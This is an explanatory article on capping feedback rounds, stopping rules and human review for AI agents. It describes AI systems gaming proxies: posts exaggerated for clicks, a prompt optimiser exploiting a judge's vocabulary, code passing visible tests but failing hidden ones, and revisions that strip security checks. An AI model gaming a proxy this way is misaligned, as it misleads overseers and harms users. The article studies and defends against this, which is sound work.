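# Iteration caps, early stopping and human checkpoints for AI agents that act on feedback

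## How feedback loops run and where they can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The program around the model, called its scaffold, passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and enforces any limits the developers have set. Many agents also receive feedback on their work, such as test results, ratings or sales figures, and revise the work in response. This loop can improve the work a good deal, but it can also raise the metric the agent is working from while harm that the metric doesn't measure builds up. Developers can limit the loop by capping the number of rounds, stopping it when measured harm rises, or requiring a person's review before it continues.

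An agent that writes social media posts for a company might publish a post, wait a day, read how many people liked, shared and clicked, and then use those figures to write and publish a new post. Each cycle in which an agent produces something, receives feedback on it and revises is a feedback round. Engagement is the proxy, the measured score that the agent is improving. The true objective is what the people who set the task want, which here might be customers who trust the brand and come back. Researchers have to measure it some other way, usually with human ratings or with tests that the agent never sees. If posts that exaggerate what a product does get more clicks, the readers who buy because of the exaggeration suffer a side effect, meaning harm or damage that the agent causes and the proxy does not count.

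The model's context, the text it processes before each output, includes the earlier posts and their figures. If the exaggerated posts did better than the sober ones, the model can continue that pattern by exaggerating again. This can happen without the agent intending harm and without any change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

In-context reward hacking happens when a model in use, with its weights fixed, raises the proxy at the expense of the true objective or with growing side effects. The older kind of reward hacking happens in training, where an algorithm adjusts the weights towards whatever earns reward, including loopholes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates training-stage from inference-stage hacking, and attributes the latter to a model's ability to adapt its output to feedback while its parameters stay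 fixed. Training can produce much the same result. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers optimised models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media, and found modest gains in performance alongside disproportionate rises in deception and disinformation. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths and the optimised model's post put the toll at 80. The example shows that a small change can make a post false, but the finding does not carry over directly to loops with fixed weights.

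*COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that write code over several attempts, traces the term to work from 2024 and reports that even the latest models still hack in context when the tests they receive as feedback are wrong. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used the term for an experiment in which a model rewrote application essays to suit a judge model. They define it narrowly, as a growing gap between the judge's scores and human scores on the same rubric, and do not include side effects. They contrast this with concurrent work by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which by their account showed, with simulated humans, that tweets refined for engagement also became more toxic. Both patterns are reasons to stop a loop, but detecting the gap in scores takes a better measure of the same quality, while detecting toxicity takes a measure of something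 the judge was not scoring.

For code there is a cleaner measurement. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, and kept a second set hidden. For a database program, the visible tests check each command alone, while the hidden tests combine several commands in one query, as the specification requires. The reward-hacking gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

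gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

An agent that passed 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 35 percentage points. This gap would not prove that the agent cheated, although the measure's name suggests it did. A program also has a gap if its parts were built honestly but fail to work together, and Zhao and colleagues found such failures far more common than deliberate exploits.

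### What a cap of ten means

Researchers and software makers count rounds in at least four different units, so a cap of ten is strict in some units and barely limits the agent in others.

The smallest unit is the turn, which is one model call in a run plus any tool calls the model requests in it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building agents on its Claude models, describes a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the relevant files, then edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass, and reports that it has finished. The run has one feedback round and four turns, since the edit and the rerun share a turn. A cap of two turns would have ended the run before the agent changed any code. Ten turns are enough for a repair of this size, but the coding runs in *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding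 agents should stop, averaged about 50 steps, so a cap of ten would end a typical run a fifth of the way through.

In the essay experiment, each round used two model calls, one for the judge's scores and comments and then one for the rewrite. Pan and colleagues ran five rounds, so a cap of ten rounds would never have stopped the loop.

A search step is far larger. An outer loop runs a coding agent repeatedly, and each step produces one new candidate solution. In the set-up of Zhao and colleagues, the outer loop picks an existing version of the program and gives it to the agent to revise. The agent may work for up to 600 seconds on each step (1,200 on compiler tasks), and a whole search usually takes two to four hours. Ten search steps can therefore include 100 minutes of agent work. If each agent run also took about 50 turns, ten steps would include about 500 turns.

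For the company's posts, a round naturally takes a day, so ten rounds mean ten days of published material, and the harm from each post accumulates before the next figures come in. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, a position paper on how programmers design such loops, Macedo (2026) classes real customer responses as true but slow feedback.

Inconsistent use of the word "turn" makes this worse. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, an entire run counts as one logical turn of a conversation, while `max_turns` limits the passes through the loop inside that run. Anthropic counts only the turns that use tools, and if a user's message is still queued when the limit is reached, the toolkit starts a new turn for it and restarts the count. Caps also multiply when one loop contains another. Ten search steps of ten turns each allow a hundred turns, so Macedo recommends a multiplicative ceiling on nested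 loops. A finding that harm rises after five rounds of essay editing can't guide a `max_turns` setting until someone converts those rounds into passes through the loop.

### What each limit observes, and what becomes of the work

An iteration cap is a preset limit on rounds, turns or search steps. The scaffold counts each one and ends the run when the count reaches the limit. Because the cap depends only on this count, it stops a run whether the run is going well or badly. Anthropic's toolkit has a turn limit and a spending limit, both off by default.

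Toolkits differ in how they handle a run that hits the cap. Anthropic's toolkit returns an error label and no final answer, though the developer can resume the session with its full context. OpenAI's raises an error unless the developer has supplied a handler that returns a prepared reply. In LangChain's *Cap the max number of iterations*, an older guide to an open-source toolkit, a run capped at two iterations returns only the sentence "Agent stopped due to max iterations."

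Much of the loss from a cap depends on whether the unfinished work is discarded or submitted. *Done, But Still Working* applied a cap to recorded coding runs, setting it at the 75th percentile of their normal length. Terminating the runs that reached the cap reduced the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points, while submitting their code as it stood reduced it by at most 4.3, for the same saving. Discarding the work also leaves the agent's file changes and posts in place. A run that stops after moving half the customer records to a new database may leave things worse than if it had finished or never begun.

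A stopping rule ends a run based on what the scaffold has observed so far. Most such rules are based on progress. Macedo describes loops that end when the agent meets the goal, when several rounds bring no improvement, or when the budget runs out. Each run should finish in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted), and running out of budget never counts as success. Macedo classified fifty published loop designs by hand and found that 74% named their end states, though designs in a public catalogue probably do this more often than those in everyday use.

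Progress rules miss in-context reward hacking because they measure progress by the proxy, which keeps improving while the agent hacks it. If engagement rises every day, for example, a detector for stalled runs won't trigger.

A trend trigger is a stopping rule that fires when measured side effects, or a signal that precedes them, rise over rounds. For the company's posts, this requires a second measurement besides engagement, perhaps from a program that checks each claim against the product's data sheet. The scaffold runs the check every round, stores the count of false claims and compares it with earlier counts. It might end the run once the count has risen twice in succession, which takes at least three readings. A more sensitive rule fires sooner but also stops more runs because of noise. Unlike a bare counter, the stored readings also let the scaffold go back to the last version from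 before the rise, which works for drafts and code but not for posts that people have already read.

A human checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait for a person's review before it continues. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out the mechanics:

1. The model requests a tool that needs approval, and the scaffold records an interruption instead of running the tool.
2. The scaffold returns the pending request together with a state from which the run can resume.
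3. A reviewer approves or rejects the request.
4. The same run continues from the saved state, possibly much later.

When a run is stopped, its unfinished work is kept and passed to a person. After a rejection, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic. Waiting for a person delays the work, and in LangChain's current toolkit an interrupted run waits indefinitely for an answer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system block the action if the review times out.

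The pause is a human checkpoint only if a person reads the request. OpenAI's sample code approves every pending request automatically, presumably as a placeholder, and the guide allows a policy to make the decision instead of a person.

The number of checkpoints in a run depends on the agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do without a person's approval. Anthropic's toolkit offers several levels. At one, the agent explores and plans but needs approval for every file edit. At another, file edits are approved automatically, and at another, a classifier model decides permission requests. At the most permissive level, the agent can use nearly every allowed tool without asking.

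### Harm in the first round

Suppose the agent's first post contains a false claim about a competitor. A cap of ten rounds would not stop the post, and neither would a cap of one. The trend trigger cannot detect a trend from a single reading, and a review after every fifth round comes four rounds late. The company can delete the post, but it cannot reach everyone who saw it. Of the three limits, only a review can stop an irreversible action in round 1, and it must take place after the model requests the action but before the tool carries it out.

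OpenAI also warns in its guide that automatic checks attached to whole agents cover only the input to the first agent in a chain and the output of the agent that produces the final answer. It therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, which in software documentation means any change that an action makes outside the program, wanted or not. Macedo also reserves human approval for irreversible steps, and found approval requirements in 36% of the fifty designs, mostly for destructive, production, financial and external actions.

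Reviewing only irreversible actions need not interrupt much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to the newsletter Latent Space, it found that about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, while about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Identifying the irreversible calls beforehand is harder, because reversibility often depends on facts that the request does not contain, such as whether a backup exists or whether anyone has opened an email.

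### What the evidence has to settle

How much a cap on rounds helps depends on when harm occurs. If most of it occurs in round 1, a cap prevents almost none of it. If every round carries the same small risk, a cap reduces harm and the number of rounds in equal proportion, which is hard to justify unless later rounds also achieve less. A cap is most useful where harm accelerates while gains level off, and a trend trigger also needs some measurable warning before the serious damage. Long runs could get worse for at least one ordinary reason. When the context fills up, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A rule against naming competitors, given once at the start, could be lost this way unless the developer keeps it in a file that the toolkit adds to every request.

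The helpfulness cost of a limit is the useful work lost because the limit ended or delayed a run. It depends on the tasks as much as on the limit. A cap of fifty turns has no effect on jobs that take ten, so it neither loses useful work nor prevents harm. A low helpfulness cost therefore counts in a limit's favor only if the same runs also show less harm.

A scaffold can enforce a cap silently or tell the model how many rounds remain, and telling it may change its behavior. A model that knows it has two rounds left might concentrate on finishing. It might also front-load, gaming the proxy earlier or harder because few rounds remain, and enough front-loading would cancel the cap's benefit. *Done, But Still Working* can calculate the effect of a silent cap exactly by cutting old recordings at the limit. It can't do this for a variant that grants extra turns and sends the agent a message, because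 the message changes the rest of the run. Measuring the agent's reaction requires new runs, some with the announcement and some without.

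## Theory: when more optimisation of a proxy starts to do harm

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exam marks are a reasonably good measure of what students know until the marks matter so much that some students cheat. If a feedback loop follows Goodhart's law, raising the proxy improves the true objective for a while and then damages it, so the best moment to stop is when the true objective peaks.

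Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explained why more optimisation of a proxy can start to do harm and derived a rule for stopping before it does. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm changes an agent's behaviour step by step to earn more reward. Those steps are part of training rather than feedback rounds, but much of the mathematics needs only a sequence of behaviours with rising proxy scores. True reward here means everything the people who set the task want, so a side effect counts as a loss of true reward.

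### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Suppose the company's posting agent can write dull posts, lively accurate posts or exaggerated ones. Its policy, the rule it follows to choose actions, is the share of each kind it writes. The possible policies form a triangle. At each corner the agent writes only one kind of post, and at the centre it writes all three equally often. A dull post gets no clicks, a lively one gets 4 thousand and an exaggerated one gets 5 thousand. Their true worth to the company is 0, 5 and 1 respectively.

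A policy's average clicks are the clicks for each kind of post, weighted by that kind's share. A weighted average like this rises fastest in the same direction everywhere in the triangle, so each reward can be represented by a direction. In this example, the directions for clicks and worth are 60° apart.

| Point on the path | Dull / lively / exaggerated | Average clicks | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
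| Centre | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Edge | 0, 4/9, 5/9 | 4.56 | 2.78 |
| Corner | 0, 0, 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

An optimiser that increases clicks as steeply as possible starts by replacing dull posts with exaggerated and lively ones, in a ratio of two to one. Worth rises too, because both kinds are worth more than dull posts. When the dull posts run out, the path has reached the edge of the triangle. From there the optimiser can get more clicks only by replacing lively posts with exaggerated ones, which lowers worth. The two rewards are the same as before, but the optimiser has no changes left that would raise both.

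Real tasks involve many situations. Karwowski and colleagues therefore describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. They write this list of frequencies as η. The possible lists form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional version of the triangle with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random. A policy's expected reward is still a weighted sum:

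J(π) = η · R

Here π is the policy and R lists the reward for each action in each situation. To compare two rewards, the researchers project both onto the directions in which policies can differ and measure the angle between the projections. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

If the angle is below 90° and the path starts inside the polytope, the first stretch must raise the true reward. The path has to turn each time it meets a face, and any turn may lead in a direction that lowers the true reward. Along the steepest path, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so later stretches point further away from the proxy's own direction. The true reward is therefore more likely to fall as optimisation continues, although it may never do so.

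To measure how often this happens, the researchers generated thousands of small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each one, they drew a random true reward and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. Then they optimised each proxy with growing pressure, from random behaviour up to the proxy's best policy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

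The effect is common but not universal, at least in these environments. The exact share is a poor guide to deployed agents, because it depends on the mix of environments and proxies and includes even tiny drops. A more useful finding is that proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger drops and earlier peaks, while the number of states made no significant difference.

### A stopping rule and its price

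A developer who knew the true reward would stop optimising the proxy when the true reward peaked. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that requires only an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Let α be the angle between the next step and the proxy. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos α. The true reward lies somewhere within θ of the proxy, so in the worst case it makes an angle of α + θ with the step, and its gain is proportional to cos(α + θ). That gain stays positive while α + θ is below 90°. Beyond 90°, the step would lower at least one possible true reward.

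The paper's rule expresses the same condition in quantities that one can compute. Stop at the first policy i for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

The left side is the proxy gain from the next step divided by how far the step changes behavior. On the right, ‖MR₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy, which is also the fastest gain possible. Dividing both sides by it gives cos α < sin θ, and this is the same as α + θ > 90°. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem.)

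For θ = 30°, the table shows the gains per unit of distance from steps at 20°, 50° and 70° to the proxy. Both rewards are scaled to length 1.

| Step | Angle with proxy | Proxy gain | Worst true gain | Best true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 0.94 | cos 50° = 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50° | 0.64 | cos 80° = 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 70° | 0.34 | cos 100° = −0.17 | 0.77 |

The rule stops after the second step. The third step would still have raised the proxy by 0.34 per unit, so a scaffold that stops only when the score levels off would continue and could do harm.

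The last column shows why the rule can give up true reward. The third step might lose 0.17 of true reward per unit or gain 0.77, and the rule rejects it in either case. In the tests, stopping prevented the drop every time, but it also lost an average of between 10% and 44% of true reward, depending on the environment. Average losses were lowest in the random networks, where half the runs lost almost nothing, and highest in the grid with a cliff, where a quarter of the runs lost more than 71%. These averages include the four-fifths of runs in which true reward never fell even without stopping. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

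Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential, which seems right given those figures. The experiments also favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers had created the true rewards and could supply the correct angle.

They also describe a version that continues after the stop. When the proxy no longer guarantees that the next step is safe, the procedure consults an expensive source of true reward, obtains a better proxy with a smaller θ, and resumes. If repeated consultation drives the error towards zero, the procedure provably ends at the best policy for the true reward. They report no experiment on this version. A person could serve as the expensive source, and each consultation would then be a human checkpoint, timed by the uncertainty in the proxy rather than by a fixed number of rounds.

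### The hacking threshold for the best of n samples

A system can over-optimise a proxy without any training or revision. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n independent answers to a prompt, a scoring model rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest rating. A larger n optimises the proxy more strongly, but it also makes the winner more likely to be an answer the scorer overrates, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

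*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point where true reward peaks. Beyond it, increasing n still raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

To locate the threshold, rank answers by their proxy percentile u, from 0 to 1. One random answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which crowds towards 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected true reward is

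f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

Suppose r(u) = u − u²⁵, so that quality tracks the proxy over most of the range, peaks near the 87th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The integral for the expected quality of the best of n answers then comes to n/(n+1) − n/(n+25). This rises from 0.46 for a single answer to a maximum of 0.67 at the threshold of 5 answers, then falls back to 0.46 at 25 and to 0.19 at 100.

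HedgeTune, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues propose, estimates the threshold from data:

1. Collect a set of answers and score each one twice, once with the proxy and once with the true reward or a costly substitute such as a stronger judge model.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Find the n at which the slope of f(n) is zero, which means solving ∫ r(u)(1 + n·ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.
4. Round the result to a whole number and use it from then on.

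The calibration happens once and requires only the scores, not the model's internal probabilities. The same method can tune a softer kind of selection, in which the sampler picks randomly among the n answers but favors those with higher scores, so that a single overrated answer doesn't always win.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy misleading only for its top-scoring answers. Even when this affected just the top 5%, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. They also trained small scoring models to imitate a larger one and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Tuning found the peak when true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, but when the small model's scores conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection. "True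 reward" in this second test was the larger model's rating, so the test shows that tuning can recover that model's preferences, but doesn't directly show that it can recover people's.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem under which the true reward has at most one peak or trough as n grows. This seems too strong in general. Suppose answers between the 30th and 70th percentiles, and between the 99th and 99.9th, have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0. The expected true reward is then f(n) = 0.7ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ. It is 0.42 at n = 2, drops to 0.11 at n = 11, and rises to 0.70 at n = 250 before falling again. An algorithm that looks for one flat point could settle on n = 2 and miss the much higher reward around n = 250. A developer can avoid this by plotting the whole curve from the same calibration data.

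Without calibration, a cap on n, the number of samples in best-of-n, guarantees very little. The theoretical paper *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) sets out two relevant inequalities. The first limits how far best-of-n can move a model's outputs from their usual distribution, to a distance d of at most ln n − (n−1)/n. The second limits the change in average scoring error over that distance to at most M·√(d/2), where M is the width of the range of possible errors. With M = 1, the average error can grow by at most 0.31 at n = 2 and 0.84 at n = 10. Since it could never grow by more than 1, the guarantee at ten samples adds little.

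### Penalising unfamiliar high scores

Any limit on n also excludes the good answers that a larger sample would have contained. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to make a large n safe instead. They assume that a scoring model is fairly accurate on typical answers and makes its worst errors on unusual ones. Their method, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers before selection. It is a form of pessimism, which means assuming the low end of the range when a value is uncertain.

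To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a small network to predict the scoring model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts well on answers like those and badly on others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = proxy score − λ × prediction error

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. In one example, a long step-by-step solution to a word problem about laundry had the wrong answer and did not follow the required format, yet the scoring model rated it near the top. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th out of 1,000.

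Yu and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with up to 512 samples per question. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, but also tested it on two harder sets. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any sample size, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Test set | Scorer alone | Scorer with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
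| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The paper describes accuracy as improving steadily with more samples, but average accuracy still drops 1.5 points from its peak. On the harder sets, the penalty could reduce the damage from a bad proxy, but selection worked best when it ignored the scorer altogether.

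An earlier method by Huang and colleagues (2025) keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the model's usual output. Yu and colleagues report that it prevents the decline but is so conservative that it often fails to beat ordinary best-of-n at a well-chosen n. Their own penalty applies to each answer separately and can accept a slightly unusual answer if its score is high enough.

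Unfamiliarity is still an imperfect sign of error. A coding agent could lose points for a correct repair because it is original. A shortcut that appears in half of the model's ordinary output would not be penalised.

### From the theorems to a deployed agent

The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a value for the angle θ, which nobody knows for a deployed agent. They suggest estimating it from expert judgments or from the way the proxy was learned. In the three-step example, a guess of 10° would permit all three steps, including the one that might do harm, while a guess of 60° would stop the run after the first. An overestimate therefore loses useful work, and an underestimate can allow as much harm as having no rule.

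Calibrating against true reward is similarly difficult, because a developer can pay a stronger judge to rate a few thousand answers, but the company may need months to learn whether its posts have built trust. The calibration also applies only while the model, the tasks and the scorer stay roughly the same. A threshold of five samples in best-of-n sampling doesn't translate into a cap of five rounds in a feedback loop, because best-of-n draws every answer from the same prompt, while the loop's context changes every round and can shift the distribution of outputs.

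An agent's rounds are not steps of steepest ascent either. One round may change a single word and the next may replace the whole approach. The stopping rule still prevents a fall in the true reward if θ is right, because the inequality of Karwowski and colleagues holds for any two policies. But if the proxy's gains don't shrink steadily, the rule may stop at a poor point. The rule is also hard to apply, because its denominator is how far the agent's behavior moved in a round. The scaffold records how much the score rose, but not this distance. Estimating it takes many sample runs, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may be expensive and noisy.

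The inequality suggests that a large change in behavior with only a small gain in score is a warning sign. No one has shown that this works as a trigger for language-model agents. Limits on the size of each change are also weaker than they look, because many small edits can add up to a large one, as Wahi points out for systems that revise their own prompts.

The theory also describes only how good the policy is when optimisation stops. That is enough for training, where users may never see the intermediate versions of a model, but it leaves out the effects of an agent's earlier posts and file changes, which stay in place.

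Robot control gives some idea of what happens when a faulty check is used to choose actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this entirely in simulation, on 60 tasks. A control model repeatedly proposed N short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the sequence that scored best for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions and compared the results with those from a perfect verifier.

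Averaged over all the tasks and types of error, more candidates still helped a little. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with the perfect verifier. Safety violations fell from 10.3% of runs to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with the perfect verifier. The errors therefore eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

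Performance on some tasks did get worse as N increased. Safe completion of a soda handover fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. In a group of tasks near simulated people, it was still 82% at N = 30 and fell to 70% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they showed the effect, and the handover figures come from ten runs per setting. Even so, no single cap on N would have suited both the handover and the group of tasks.

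Unsafe actions that the verifier missed are a more general concern. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the number of decisions that led to such an action rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, even when the selection rule excluded every action with a predicted violation. A stronger filter on the same predictions would not help, because the predictions contain no sign of the problem. Softer selection modestly raised safe completion at N = 75, from 48.7% to 53.0% for one type of error and from 44.5% to 45.8% for another. Wahi concludes that stopping rules need evidence of task quality from outside the score that the system is optimising.

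### Proxies that reward harm from the start

These methods are all meant to find a peak in the true reward, but some proxies don't produce one. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns as n grows: the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, in which case the best n is 1.

In Wahi's numerical example, a model produces five kinds of output. The most common kind makes up half of the total and is worthless, but it gets the highest proxy score. With one sample, the average proxy score is 0.75 and the average true reward is 0.31. Wahi's figures imply that taking the better of two samples raises the proxy score to 0.85 and cuts the true reward to 0.18. With the best of five, the proxy score rises to 0.90 and the true reward falls to 0.03. The penalty on unfamiliar answers would probably not help, since the worthless output is also the most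 familiar.

The triangle of posts shows another way for this to happen. Clicks and worth rise together at first only because the agent starts out writing some dull posts, which it can replace. If it writes none, it starts on the edge of the triangle, and its first step towards more clicks lowers worth even though the angle between the two rewards is still 60°. A capable language model may often start near such an edge, because its training has already removed many of the obviously poor options.

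Wahi also reports a case from a production system in which an optimiser revised the prompt of a model that looked for defects. One revision introduced vocabulary that the judge model favoured, and the share of explanations passing the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Because the exploit appeared in a single revision and precision, the true measure, never rose, there was no peak at which a stopping rule could have halted the optimiser.

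Developers can catch the worst of these cases before deployment with a small calibration that measures true reward for one sample and for the better of two by proxy score, or for the agent's first draft and its first revision. An immediate fall in true reward is strong evidence against using the proxy at all, although in the fall-then-rise pattern it would eventually recover at larger n. For a specific exploit, it may be simplest to remove what the exploit depends on. For example, if an agent can score well by reading stored answers, blocking access to them in the scaffold prevents this however many rounds the agent runs.

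## Experiments that vary the number of refinement rounds

The most direct way to test whether harm grows with rounds is to run a loop for a fixed number of rounds and measure the harm after each one. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) did this for security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. They concluded that a model should work on code for at most three rounds before a person reviews it.

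### Ten rounds of improvements to secure code

The experiment started with ten samples of C and Java code for security-critical jobs, such as checking login tokens and building database queries. Analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in any of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revised each sample on request, then revised its own result, and so on for ten rounds. The requests asked for speed, new features, better security or simply better code, and each chain of revisions used only one of these four types. This produced 40 chains and 400 versions, with no human edits between rounds.

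Each round here is a single model call. The researchers checked every version by hand and with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, but they never gave the model the results. The model had no score to raise, so the vulnerabilities are side effects of ordinary editing rather than reward hacking.

Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The totals depended heavily on the request.

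| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30.4%) |
| Run faster | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (42.7%) |
| Make it better | 67 | 14 | Input validation (29.8%) |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21.1%) |

These add up to 387, or less than one per version, so the totals presumably count a vulnerability once however many rounds it survives.

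Some of the security flaws appeared in the first two rounds. Asked to speed up a memory-allocation function, the model removed the bounds checks in round 1. By round 7 it had written its own memory manager, which sometimes used memory that the program had already released. In round 2 of a chain where the only request was for better database code, the model removed the protection that keeps a user's input from running as a command.

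The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, appears only in the abstract. Readers can't check it because the results give no count of critical vulnerabilities by round. The starting samples had no known vulnerabilities, so the rise must be measured from a later round, presumably the first.

The code became more complex over the rounds, and more complex code tended to have more vulnerabilities (correlation 0.64). A 10% increase in complexity went with 14.3% more vulnerabilities, so Shukla and colleagues suggest monitoring complexity as a warning sign. In a regression that included complexity, round number and style of request, round number still predicted vulnerabilities, but its coefficient was less than half that of complexity (0.28 against 0.64). The regression treats all 400 versions of the code as independent although they descend from ten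 samples, so these estimates are less certain than the published intervals imply.

### Where the limit of three comes from

Shukla and colleagues advise developers to allow no more than three consecutive rounds without human review, and to restart the count after each review. They also recommend that a developer review the work between rounds and that a thorough security review follow every round. A team that followed all of this advice would never reach the three-round limit, because the developer's review between rounds would restart the count each time.

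The data support limiting the number of rounds, but not a limit of three specifically. Statistical tests showed a difference between rounds 1–3 and rounds 8–10, but none between neighbouring rounds. The reported averages place round 3 in the middle group, where the count had already more than doubled. Three is also a familiar limit in code repair, for reasons that have little to do with security. *SAFEdit* (2026), a code-editing system, stops after three rounds because earlier work suggested that a modest number balances accuracy and computation well. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of how much each extra repair round helps, describes one tool that works within three turns and another that allows ten iterations.

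The experiment had no arm with a cap, but the model had no information about how many rounds remained, so its code after round 3 is what a silent cap of three would have delivered. The lack of an arm with human review is a larger gap. Without one, the experiment can't show how many vulnerabilities a reviewer would have caught, or what the model would have done next with the corrected code. It also can't show how much helpfulness would be lost by stopping at three rounds. The researchers recorded whether each version still worked but don't report those results, and they don't report how much faster or more capable the code became.

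In Shukla and colleagues' averages, the count rose from zero to 2.1 within the first round or two, by another 2.6 over the next three or four, and by only 1.5 over the four after that. The damage therefore seems to have accumulated more slowly in later rounds, although they describe it as accelerating.

A process that never changes can produce this curve. Suppose every round fixes a fifth of the vulnerabilities already in the code and adds 1.4 new ones:

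next count = 0.8 × current count + 1.4

Starting from zero, and taking the "first rounds" to be rounds 1 and 2, this gives nearly the reported averages.

| Rounds | Reported average | Constant process |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 8 to 10 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Two adjustable numbers can easily fit three averages, so the match doesn't prove that the model worked this way. But it shows that the rise can be explained without acceleration. It also gives a rough idea of what a cap could do. The count would be 3.4 after round 3 and 6.2 after round 10, so stopping after round 3 would avoid a little under half of the final count. Even a perfect review after round 3 would return the code to the start of the curve, where the count rises fastest.

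In this illustration, a program that began with ten vulnerabilities would have about 7.3 after ten rounds. Shukla and colleagues chose samples with no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only stay at zero or rise. Some of the increase over successive rounds may therefore result from starting with code that had no known vulnerabilities.

### Starting from ordinary code

Models' own first drafts leave more room for improvement. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) gave five code-writing models three rounds to reflect on their code and correct it. Roughly a quarter to a third of their first outputs contained vulnerabilities. The share of secure outputs rose by 6.00 percentage points in the first round, 1.66 in the second and 1.03 in the third. The corrections removed more vulnerabilities than they introduced. In the first round, for example, QwenCoder made nearly 8%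 of cases secure and fewer than 1% insecure.

*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) also found that repeated prompting extended security protections, especially broad ones such as session management and time-outs, but a few weaknesses persisted. It measured whether protections were present, so it could miss a new flaw elsewhere in the program.

These experiments differ from the ten-round one in both the starting code and the request, which is for security throughout. The security-focused chains in Shukla's experiment used a similar request but started from clean code. They still produced 38 vulnerabilities, and only 27% of their rounds brought a net improvement in security, mostly in the first three rounds. This suggests that the starting code matters even when the request is for security, although the models and measures also differ.

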